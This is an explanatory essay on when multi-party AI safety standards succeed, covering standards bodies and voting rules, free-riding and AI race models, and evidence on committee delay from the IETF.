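# What determines whether many-party AI safety standard-setting succeeds

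## What is an AI safety standard, and when has one succeeded?

An AI safety standard is an agreed rule or procedure that several parties expect one another to follow to reduce the harm AI systems might do. Standards may be voluntary or legally binding. The parties are usually governments or companies. The most important companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

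The words "of their time" matter because the boundary of frontier AI moves as the technology improves. For this reason, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by what it can do rather than by a fixed level of computing power. A company can therefore become a frontier developer, or stop being one, while a standard that names it stays the same.

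Professional standards bodies use the word "standard" more narrowly. HZN's *Standard*, an entry by Croatia's national standards body, defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) lists voluntary application among the founding principles of European standardisation, and the EU's legal definition adds that compliance "is not compulsory". These definitions exclude much of what happens in AI, including promises that several companies make together at the White House without a recognised standards body, and statutory bans, which are compulsory. The wider sense covers both, because each is a rule that several parties expect one another to keep.

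### What a standard can fix

A standard can specify a procedure, a test, a threshold or a prohibition. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (Sankaran, 2025) describes one such procedure, ISO/IEC 23894, which organisations use to identify, assess and treat the risks of their AI systems. ISO/IEC 24027 is closer to a test, because it offers methods for checking whether a system treats some groups of people unfairly.

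A threshold is a measured level that triggers a duty. Developers might agree to withhold any model that scores above a certain mark on questions about making a biological weapon. The World Internet Conference recommends setting such capability thresholds before a model goes into use, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Other standards are prohibitions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, as described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

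These forms differ in how much they constrain the parties. A company can follow a risk-management procedure fully and still release the same model it would have released without one. A prohibition doesn't allow this, but someone has to define the forbidden act, and parties argue over the definition. Many documents combine the forms. For example, a safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. It usually contains thresholds, tests that show whether a model has crossed them, and a procedure for what happens next. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, frontier developers promised to publish such frameworks.

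### Who sets standards, and with what force

Three kinds of body do most of the work: intergovernmental forums, formal standards organisations, and companies acting together.

Only governments make decisions in an intergovernmental forum. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, distinguishes between formal organisations with a founding document (such as the World Health Organization), bodies that serve a single treaty, and informal groups (such as the G7). The G7 takes no formal votes and issues a text when every member finds it acceptable. Larger organisations can also reach very wide agreement. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but had not adopted the recommendation as of March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. This is a considerable gap because many frontier developers are American.

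A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, while declarations and codes of conduct are not legally binding. Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) defines hard law as precise, binding obligations that a third party has the authority to interpret and apply. Soft law is weaker in one or more of these respects, but Abbott and Snidal stress that states and firms often prefer it, as they mostly have for AI. The Carnegie Endowment expects early progress to rest on nonbinding agreements because negotiating and ratifying a treaty is slow and, for many AI issues, impossible in the short and medium term.

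Formal standards organisations work differently. The two best-known international ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have run a joint committee on AI, called SC 42, since 2017. Experts from industry, universities, government and consumer groups write the drafts, and ISO asks them to act as independent experts, not as national delegates. But under the *Directives* that govern ISO and IEC technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026), each country has one vote in a joint committee and companies have none, whatever their market share.

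To pass, a draft needs votes in favour from at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions are not counted, nor are votes against that come without technical comments. The second requirement is often stricter. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, 22 votes in favour meet the first requirement, but the eight votes against are 27 percent of the total, so the draft fails. Before any ballot, the committee's chair must also judge that there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition, on matters of substance, from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not mean unanimity, and the *Directives* explicitly give objectors a right to be heard but no veto.

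In Europe, the members of CEN and CENELEC are again national standards bodies, but their votes are weighted. Consumer, environmental and trade-union organisations may submit an opinion on a draft during CEN's *Formal Vote*, but they cannot vote. CEN-CENELEC (2023) explains the special rules that have applied since July 2023 to standards requested by the European Commission. These rules centre on the national bodies of the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A third European organisation, ETSI, covers telecommunications and lets companies take part directly.

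An ISO/IEC standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it mandatory. European standards have more force. Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* notes that every CEN member country must adopt a new European standard as its national one and withdraw any conflicting national standard. A standard that the Commission requests to support a particular law can also become a "harmonised standard". A product that meets it receives a presumption of conformity (European Union, 2012), which means the authorities presume that the product satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then show in another way that it obeys the law. A CEN-CENELEC committee is writing standards of this kind for the AI Act.

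Finally, companies can set standards by making joint pledges. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies agreed with the Biden administration on voluntary safeguards that included security testing and monitoring for bias and privacy risks. Each company decides whether to sign such a pledge, usually after some negotiation over the wording, and there is no vote. An industry association is a little more formal because its members adopt rules under its charter, but those rules apply only to members, who can leave. Neither a pledge nor an association's code creates a legal duty by itself.

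These bodies overlap, and none has authority over the others. The Carnegie Endowment calls such an arrangement a regime complex. One drawback, it says, is that a government unhappy with the rules in one forum can turn to another or found a new one.

### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

Most of what scholars know about standards committees comes from studying standards for plugs, screws, telephones and computer networks. How much of it applies to AI safety depends on what incentives the parties have to break a standard after agreeing to it.

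Two manufacturers choosing a plug shape face a coordination problem, meaning that everyone gains by following the rule once they have agreed on it. Each might earn $3 million if they choose the same shape, because customers can use either firm's products anywhere, but only $1 million if they choose different ones. Once both have settled on a shape, a firm that switches alone drops from $3 million to $1 million, so the standard doesn't need an inspector to enforce it. The firms may fight bitterly over whose plug becomes the standard, since each would like to avoid retooling, but the fight ends once they agree.

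Now suppose two AI developers can each run a safety test that costs 3. Each test makes a serious accident less likely, and an accident would damage the whole industry, so a test by either company is worth 2 to each of them. If both test, each gets benefits of 4 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 1. If neither tests, each gets 0. If only one tests, it loses 1 and its rival gains 2. Whatever the other company does, skipping the test saves 3 and gives up only 2. So both have reason to skip it, and both get 0 when they could have had 1. This is a cooperation problem, which game theorists call the prisoners' dilemma. Each party gains by breaking the rule, even though all would be better off if all kept it.

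Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, drew this distinction for agreements between states, using "collaboration" for what is called cooperation here. Stein argues that coordination is self-enforcing because defecting immediately harms the defector, even if no one retaliates. Collaboration has no such automatic penalty, so it needs ways to watch for cheating and secure compliance. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, apply the same distinction to standards and argue that the two problems call for different mixtures of private and public governance.

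Few standards fall neatly on one side. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) objects to sorting agreements into two categories at all. Fearon argues that nearly every agreement begins with bargaining, because there are many ways to write the text and the parties rank them differently. In most cases, the parties then face the problem of enforcing what they chose. Rules for air traffic control are among the few exceptions that more or less enforce themselves.

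AI safety standards support Fearon's argument. Agreeing on a common form for reporting accidents with AI systems is mostly a coordination problem, since everybody benefits from reports they can compare. But anyone who has had an embarrassing accident has a reason not to fill in the form honestly. Similarly, two companies may both want a shared method for testing models because it saves each of them the work of inventing one, but each would rather not delay a launch to run the test.

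Evidence from technical compatibility standards is a reasonable guide to how parties will bargain over an AI safety standard, including how long committees take, how voting rules affect a draft, and who wins when rivals each push their own design. It is a much weaker guide to whether they will comply with the result, because a manufacturer has no motive to break a plug standard in secret. Arms control and environmental treaties are a better comparison for compliance.

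In Fearon's model, agreements are easier to enforce when parties expect to deal with one another for a long time, because a party that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But the same expectation makes bargaining harder and can delay agreement, because the terms will last and each party has more reason to hold out for better ones. A single verdict of "success" or "failure" would hide whether parties had trouble reaching an agreement or keeping it.

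### Five tests of success

It is better, then, to ask five questions about any standard.

1. Did the parties reach agreement? A body passes if it adopts a text at all. This is the easiest thing to count and probably the least informative. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, point to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and report that companies are unsure which of the many rules on offer they should follow.
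2. How deep is the agreement? Depth is how far a standard requires parties to change what they would have done anyway. The comparison is with what would have happened without the standard, so a strict-sounding rule has no depth if everyone already met it.
3. Do the essential parties take part? Participation means which parties join and how much of the relevant activity they account for. An essential party is one whose absence would defeat the purpose of the standard. Which parties are essential depends on the danger. A standard against biased hiring software does some good for every firm that adopts it. A standard against publishing a model that could help start an epidemic needs every developer able to build one, since a single release is enough.
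4. Do the parties comply? Compliance is whether parties do what the standard says. It measures conduct against the text, and so it reveals nothing about whether the text asked for much.
5. Does the body revise the standard in time? A plug shape can stay as it is for decades. ISO/IEC allow a new standard up to five years before its first compulsory review and up to twelve years between later ones, although a committee may start a revision whenever it likes. A test of what AI models can do may be out of date long before then.

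Answers to whether a standard has succeeded can differ widely, as an invented case shows. Eight companies train frontier models. After four months of talks, six of them sign a standard that requires each to spend two weeks before every release testing whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Five of the six already tested for two weeks, and the sixth for one. All six keep to the standard. One of the two companies that did not sign has the most capable model in the world and sells it untested. Two years later, the test still consists of typed questions and answers, though the newest models can plan and run laboratory work themselves.

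The standard meets the criteria for agreement and compliance, and the body that made it can truthfully announce that every member complied. It fails the criteria for depth, participation and revision.

Suppose the body had instead asked for thirteen weeks of testing by an outside laboratory. Only four companies sign, all of which were already testing for two weeks. Three complete the thirteen weeks, but the fourth releases its model after six because a rival is about to launch. Compliance is 75 percent, down from 100 percent under the first version. But in each round of releases, the signatories do 37 more weeks of testing than they would have done without the standard (eleven more at each of three companies and four more at the other), while the first version added only one week. The second version is far better on depth, but ranking the two by compliance would put it lower. Neither version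 covers the company with the most capable model, and if one untested release is enough to cause a catastrophe, that gap may matter more than the 37 extra weeks.

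## Why would a party break a standard it wants everyone to keep?

The developer that cut thirteen weeks of testing to six because a rival was about to launch may have wanted every company, itself included, to test for the full period. It may still have gained by stopping early while the others carried on. Economists call it free-riding when a party benefits from others' restraint without exercising any itself. Whether free-riding ruins a standard depends largely on what the others do next, and a small model shows how. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

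### Six developers and one standard

Suppose n developers have agreed on a standard. A developer that keeps it loses c in each round, where a round might be one generation of models. Each developer that keeps it also gives a benefit b to every developer, itself included, because an accident anywhere would hurt the whole industry. Let n be 6, b be 2 and c be 5.

If all six developers keep the standard, each receives 12 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 7. If one breaks it while the other five keep it, the breaker receives 10 and gives up nothing, so it is 3 better off, and each of the other five drops from 7 to 5. If all six break it, each gets 0. In a single round this is the prisoners' dilemma again, now with six players, because a developer that breaks the standard saves 5 and loses only the 2 it would have gained from its own restraint.

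Repetition can change this. Suppose the developers expect to meet round after round, and any breach that they detect ends cooperation for good, a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger. Let d, the discount factor, be the weight a developer puts on a payoff one round away compared with the same payoff now. Keeping the standard yields 7 in every round, which is worth 7/(1 − d) today. Breaking it yields 10 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping is at least as good when

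d ≥ (c − b) / ((n − 1)b)

which comes to 3/10, or 0.3. The top of the fraction is what a developer gains by breaking the standard for one round, and the bottom is what the other developers' restraint is worth to it. A threshold of 0.3 asks for very little patience.

But this assumes that the others notice a breach at once. If it goes unseen for L rounds, the breaker collects 10 in each of them, and d must be at least 0.3^(1/L). This minimum is 0.55 for two rounds, 0.74 for four and 0.86 for eight.

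Developers keep the standard if d^L ≥ 0.3, where d^L is the weight a developer considering a breach gives to the moment when the others will find out. Fast change in AI lowers d, and therefore this weight, because a developer has little future cooperation to protect if it expects that within two generations one company will be too far ahead to catch or the agreed test will be useless. Suppose d would be 0.95 in a settled industry, and each round carries a 10 percent chance of an upheaval that makes cooperation worthless. Then d falls to about 0.86, and the standard holds even if breaches take four rounds to detect. With a 30 percent chance, d is about 0.67 and the standard fails at that lag, although it would still hold easily if breaches were detected at once. Quick detection can therefore make up for fast change. More frequent releases do no harm by themselves. If a round lasts three months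 instead of a year, a one-year lag covers four rounds, but developers also discount each of those rounds less, and the two effects cancel.

The number of developers has little effect here. If each keeper's restraint is worth 12 in total, however many developers share it, the required d rises from 0.30 with six developers to 0.39 with twenty, and it never goes above 0.42 however large the group. Keeping b at 2 would make a larger group easier to hold together, because a breaker would have more to lose, but that assumption is too generous, since one company's safety test does not become more valuable whenever another company enters the market. Lengthening the detection lag from one round to four made the standard much harder to sustain than adding developers did.

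The number of developers matters more if they differ in patience. The trigger ends cooperation for everybody when any developer breaks the standard, so cooperation depends on the least patient one. If each developer has an independent 90 percent chance of being patient enough, the chance that they all are is 53 percent with six developers and 12 percent with twenty.

### Would the others carry out the threat?

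A grim trigger, which permanently ends cooperation after a breach, also hurts the parties that use it. When one of the six breaks the standard, each of the others loses 2. If they respond by ending cooperation, each loses another 5. With twenty developers sharing the fixed benefit, each of the others loses 0.6 from the breach and another 6.4 from the punishment. They would be strongly tempted to condemn the breach but keep following the standard, and a developer that foresees this can break the standard and collect the breaker's payoff indefinitely.

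Developers can credibly threaten to stop following a standard if one of them breaks it, in the sense that once each expects the rest to stop, its best response is to stop too. But the group as a whole would gain by agreeing not to carry out the threat. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would not gain by agreeing to waive its punishments. Penalties that fall mainly on the breaker, such as trade restrictions, might avoid the problem, but someone has to be willing to impose them.

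Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled what treaties can achieve when no third party can enforce them. One model jointly determines how many countries sign, the terms of the agreement and how non-signatories behave, while the other is an infinitely repeated game in which the agreement must be renegotiation-proof. In both, when many countries share the resource, an agreement improves little on what they would do without one. A large coalition holds together only when the gains from cooperation are small.

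The six-developer model reproduces this if we replace the grim trigger with the assumption that coalition members keep the standard only while doing so leaves them better off as a group. Two members would each gain 4 and lose 5, so they won't keep it. Three would each gain 6 and lose 5, for a net gain of 1. A coalition of three is stable because if one member leaves, the other two stop keeping the standard and the leaver's payoff falls from 1 to 0. A coalition of four is unstable because any member can leave knowing that the remaining three will continue, which raises its payoff from 3 to 6. The result is three members with 1 each and three free-riders with 6 each, though all six would have had 7 if everyone had kept the standard.

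If the cost of keeping the standard rises from 5 to 11, the developers gain only if all six keep it. The agreement would collapse if any one of them left, so all six stay. Full participation therefore occurs exactly when it brings the developers very little, in this case a gain of 1 each.

*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick. A coalition does more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which punishes both the country that left and the coalition. The threat is credible because the remaining members would want to do less anyway. For the same reason, it is usually too mild to hold a large group together.

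Yet large environmental treaties exist. Harstad puts the average membership at 25 countries in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, and some treaties have well over a hundred. One explanation is that they require little of their members. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) found that a coalition can be large, and can grow over time, if its members cooperate only partially. Of the five tests, such a coalition does better on participation by doing worse on depth.

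Harstad offers another explanation, using a model in which countries choose both how much to emit and how much to invest in green technology. If a treaty fixes both, very few countries join, as in the earlier theory. If it fixes emissions alone, the coalition can be much larger. This is because countries invest less when a new negotiation is close, since a country with plenty of green technology will have to cut its emissions more under the next treaty. When an expected member stays out, the others sign a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Everyone then invests less, which hurts the absent country too. The threat works because waiting is in the other members' interest, but they must also believe that the absent country will return to negotiate on much the same terms. That is plausible for states negotiating over the climate, but less so for AI developers if one of them can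 use the interval to build a decisive lead.

Staying out of a standard is also different from cheating on it. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes the incentive to join a treaty with a deep commitment from the incentives to remain in it and comply with it. Better detection helps with compliance, but it can't stop a party from leaving openly. Voluntary AI commitments are easy to leave, and a developer can also rewrite its own commitments, as Anthropic did with its safety policy in 2026.

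### When one winner takes the prize

In the repeated game, every round is like the one before, but some developers and governments believe they are in a race that will end, with a lasting advantage for whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of such a race.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first such AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a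 rival's success as no better than a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters a lot and skipping precautions does little to help a team win.

When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. The number of teams, n, is in the denominator because a lower safety level hurts a team only if it would have won anyway. With more teams, each is less likely to have won, so it has less to lose by lowering its safety level. The formulas for this case and two others give the following chances of disaster.

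| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The first three rows show the model's best-known results, which are that more teams, more enmity and more information can each raise the risk. More information can do so because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. In the last two rows, however, where teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1 percent. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When enmity and μ are both low, it can also be safer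 for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

Information about rivals was purely helpful in the repeated game but is mostly harmful in the one-off race, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In the repeated game, a developer learns whether its rivals have kept the standard. It can then respond to a breach, and the prospect of that response discourages breaches. In the race, a team learns how capable its rivals are, and therefore how much safety it must give up to beat them, and no later round exists in which to punish anyone. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, since an inspector who checks a company's safety tests may also find out how good its unreleased model is, though verification methods differ in how much they reveal.

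Armstrong and colleagues' results depend on assuming that precautions always slow a team down, that only the winner's precautions matter, that teams cannot make binding agreements, and that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the last assumption by adding luck. In this model, if a small lead almost guarantees victory, it is riskier for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Otherwise, knowing each other's capabilities is safer, because rivals that turn out to be far apart compete less fiercely. The 2013 warning about information therefore applies to close races in which a small lead decides the winner.

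The effect of the number of competitors has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts a larger share to speed and makes a disaster more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects that achieving AGI would do it more harm than good.

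Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This is an extreme form of free-riding, because the firm's restraint would not make it any safer. A company can therefore lobby for strict common rules and race in their absence without hypocrisy, since rules that bind its rivals would remove the pressure on it to race.

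One result in this model is more hopeful than any in the six-developer game, where a developer that keeps the standard alone loses 3. If a firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too, and all the firms may end up better off. But making the commitment convincing is difficult.

### When a breach endangers the breaker

In a prisoners' dilemma, a party gains by breaking the standard while the others keep it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the usual case for racing as a game in which two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They argue that 4 is too high because a race makes catastrophes more likely, the winner would suffer from them too, and being first may not bring the lasting dominance that advocates of racing expect. If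 racing alone is worth less than 3, neither side wants to race while the other holds back. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each side holds back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when two states competing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field, would race and when they would pause. It assumes that a state which races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. If governments consider loss of control bad enough, both pause without an agreement. If they consider it less bad than losing the race, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, some cases require trust for a pause, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. A smaller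 prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain.

The 15 percent is a rough estimate that Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys, and a pause depends on the harm governments perceive. The model can therefore be used to identify conditions for a pause, but not to predict whether governments will come to see the danger that way.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply similar reasoning to an agreement that is already in force. They propose AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing. In an appendix they ask when two rival blocs would stick to an agreement that relied on such chips. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc, and winning an unrestricted race is worth U. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which an unrestricted race causes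 with probability p. If q is the chance that the first bloc to cheat goes on to win the race, the agreement is stable when

U × (1 − p) × q < 1

With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, a bloc gains by cheating only if q is above 0.74. (The six-developer model's 0.74 measures something else, and the match is a coincidence.) Quick detection keeps q near one half, because the other bloc can respond before the cheater builds much of a lead. The threshold is sensitive to how much a bloc values victory, and falls to 0.56 if U is 2 and p is unchanged.

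Aarne and Petrie also state that the agreement is stable for any value of q if p exceeds 1/U, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U. With U = 1.5, the chance of catastrophe therefore has to exceed only one-third, not two-thirds. The error makes agreements look more fragile than they are in the model when U is below 2, and sturdier when U is above 2. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one of the model's simplifications may make cheating look less tempting than it is. The model treats losing to a rival as no better than perishing in a catastrophe, but a state would probably rather lose. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on q drops from 0.74 to 0.68.

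*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of detection lag. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Pacing means developing AI no faster than safety research allows. Each firm learns what the other has built only after a delay, when the other deploys it.

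If the risk is low, no firm will pace, however short the delay. If it is high enough, both can pace however long the delay, since racing ahead unseen isn't worth the danger. In between, both can pace only if the delay is short enough. Suppose, for illustration, that safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, that a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and that its discount rate is 3. Suppose also that the risk of disaster per unit of time is the same however far AI is ahead of safety research. Pacing then fails at any risk below 0.5. At a risk of 0.6, it can hold with a delay of up to 0.09 units of time, and at 0.9 with a delay up to about seven times as long. At 1 or above, it can hold with any delay.

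This changes the lesson of the six-developer model in two ways. A longer lag still makes a standard harder to keep, but how much lag the parties can tolerate depends on how dangerous they think a breach is. The pace of AI also matters relative to the pace of safety research, so faster safety research helps sustain restraint, as does greater patience. Fudenberg and Koh also find a range of risks in which the threat to race forever after a breach is credible, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But both firms would still gain by forgiving the breach, so this doesn't solve the problem that Barrett addressed by requiring agreements to be renegotiation-proof.

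Nearly all of these newer models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to AGI, lists this as a limitation. One result that does extend to larger groups comes from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which studies firms that can stop developing AI but cannot start again. If every firm sees immediately when another stops, none of them will go beyond a certain level of technology, however many firms there are. Each knows that the others will see it stop, and that the last firm still developing will want to stop too. As in the repeated game, having many players is a small obstacle when everyone can see what everyone else is doing.

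With slow detection, the same firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops falls behind for too long before its rival finds out and follows. Faster detection removes this danger if each firm is sure that the other is rational, but it can backfire if each suspects that the other will never stop. Firms that agree to stop on a set date are then tempted to keep going until they confirm that the other has stopped, and faster detection makes this more tempting by shortening the wait. In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent. An agreed stopping date can hold if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, both firms race to disaster. If it takes less than 0.6 units, a firm is better off stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow.

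## Do more parties make a standard harder to agree?

A large membership looks like a serious handicap when a group is trying to agree on a standard, because many bodies will not adopt a text while any member objects. Once the standard is in force, a large group can keep to it almost as well as a small one, provided its members are equally patient and spot breaches quickly.

### What a veto does to the odds

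Suppose a draft passes only if every party accepts it, and each party independently accepts with probability 0.95. With n parties, the chance of passing is 0.95^n, or 74 percent with six parties, 36 percent with 20 and 0.2 percent with 120. For 120 parties to have the same 74 percent chance as six, each would have to accept with probability 0.997.

Real parties do not decide independently. Governments vote with their allies, and companies with similar products want similar rules. If 120 states belong to six blocs whose members always vote together, the chance of passing is back to 74 percent. Simcoe notes in *Standard Setting Committees* (2010) that large standards committees often consist of a few coalitions of roughly equal strength, so a head count overstates the number of separate decisions.

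The calculation also assumes a single vote on a fixed text, but negotiators who hear an objection usually rewrite the clause in question. A large group's chance of reaching agreement is therefore much higher than 0.2 percent. But a large group either takes longer to agree or weakens the text until no one objects, which makes agreement easier at the expense of depth.

The decision rule matters even more. If everybody votes and each party again accepts with probability 0.95, a veto gives very different results from the ISO/IEC limit, under which no more than a quarter of the votes cast may be against.

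| Parties | Every party must accept | No more than a quarter may object |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 97% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.97% |
| 120 | 0.2% | nearly 100% |

Under the ISO/IEC limit, adding parties makes this draft more likely to pass. In a group of six, two parties could object by chance, and their third of the votes would be enough to defeat the draft. In a group of 120, the share of objectors will almost certainly be close to 5 percent. Adding parties helps only if the draft is popular. If each party accepts with probability 0.6, the chance of passing is 23 percent with six parties and less than 0.1 percent with 120. The result of a vote in a large group will therefore reliably reflect the general opinion of its members, unless each member has a veto, in which case the result depends on the most reluctant one.

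Big processes can sometimes be quick, partly because participants don't always have a veto. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI had hundreds of participants, none of whom had one, and took less than a year.

### What slows a committee down

The best evidence on committees comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards the internet runs on. Its first meeting, in 1986, had 21 participants, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, according to Simcoe (2006), in *Delay and de jure standardization*. Its work slowed considerably in the 1990s, but the growth in numbers may not fully explain this, because the mix of participants also changed. Companies supplied about half of the participants in 1993 and over 80 percent in 2001, because the internet had become commercial.

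In a 2010 paper, Simcoe tries to isolate the effect of business interests. The paper covers 2,601 proposals that 249 IETF working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. Of these, 1,053 became proposed standards, 553 were published as documents without standard status, and nearly all the rest expired. Proposed standards took an average of 774 days from first version to last.

The 553 non-standards documents, which took 595 days on average, serve as the control group. They go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, so a slow chairperson or a difficult technology should delay them as much as it delays a standard. But the IETF doesn't endorse them, and nobody has to build products to match, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial participants delay standards but not these documents, the likely cause is conflict over whose technology becomes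 the standard.

Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on each group's mailing list that had a company-style address (the paper's "suit-to-beard ratio"). Standards took 7.8 days longer, relative to the non-standards documents, for each additional percentage point in this share. The share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months for a typical standard.

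The 2010 paper's estimate varies with the method. It falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 days, with a wide margin of error, when he corrects for authors who move a controversial proposal off the standards track. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) also links the slowdown to conflicts that commercialisation created.

Companies did not join working groups at random, so the study is weaker than an experiment would be. They may have been drawn to standards that were going to be hard to settle anyway. The control group corrects for this only if the same difficulties would also have delayed the non-standards documents. Simcoe's regressions do control for a group's email volume and the number of proposals it had under review, both of which tend to rise with group size, so the delay is unlikely to come simply from busier groups.

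Across six areas of technology, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added from roughly zero to 11.7 days, and the effect was largest where new products were appearing fastest. AI companies are at least as commercial as the internet firms of the 1990s, and their products change faster. Standards with university or non-profit authors also took about five months longer, relative to the control group, than those with only commercial authors, though the gap was smaller and statistically uncertain within single working groups. Simcoe suggests that these authors, who usually work on just one or two standards, have little to trade for a rival's support.

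The IETF has remained slow since then. Huitema (2021) found that a sample of its documents from 2018 took three years and four months on average, including two years and ten months of working group discussion. The average also includes three to four months of final editing, which Simcoe's 774 days leave out.

Simcoe's paper also models a committee that needs unanimity, but the model gives no simple answer on whether larger committees find it harder to agree. Each member sponsors a design, and the designs improve from one round to the next. In every round, the member with the best design asks the others to accept it and may offer them concessions, such as cheap licences for its patents. Some delay is useful because a later design may be better. Delay becomes wasteful only if winning brings a private profit and the member making a concession loses more than the recipient gains.

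A larger committee has more members to win over, but each member is less likely to get its own design chosen by holding out, so adding members can lengthen or shorten the delay. In a very large committee, the weaker incentive to hold out outweighs the difficulty of winning over more members, and the delay approaches the ideal length.

Concessions are not always possible. Companies may fear that paying a rival for its vote would break competition law, and some designs cannot be merged. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models the resulting standoff as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Each of two sponsors knows the quality of its own design but not of its rival's. The sponsor with the better design holds out longer and wins, but both sides lose value while they wait.

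The length of the wait depends on vested interest, v, which Farrell and Simcoe define as

v = (W − L) / L

where W is the winner's share of the standard's value and L is the loser's. Suppose a design's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and both sponsors discount the future at 10 percent a year. If the winner gets one and a half times as much as the loser, their formula gives an average wait of 1.1 years. If the winner gets twice as much, the average is 2.3 years. If both get the same, neither has any reason to wait.

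*The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) studies contests over a standard in which every firm loses money until the contest ends, even after it has given up on its own design. In these contests, adding surplus competitors does not change when each firm gives up. The contest can still last longer, because a larger field is more likely to contain two firms that are both prepared to wait.

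Farrell and Simcoe propose having a neutral party break the deadlock. It lets the sponsors fight for a while so that the weakest designs drop out, then picks one of the survivors at random. In the example above, it should step in after about 1.4 years if the winner gets one and a half times the loser's share, and after about 1.2 years if the winner gets double. The neutral party could be a committee member with a casting vote, or a government agency that accepts whatever the industry agrees on by a deadline and otherwise chooses the standard itself.

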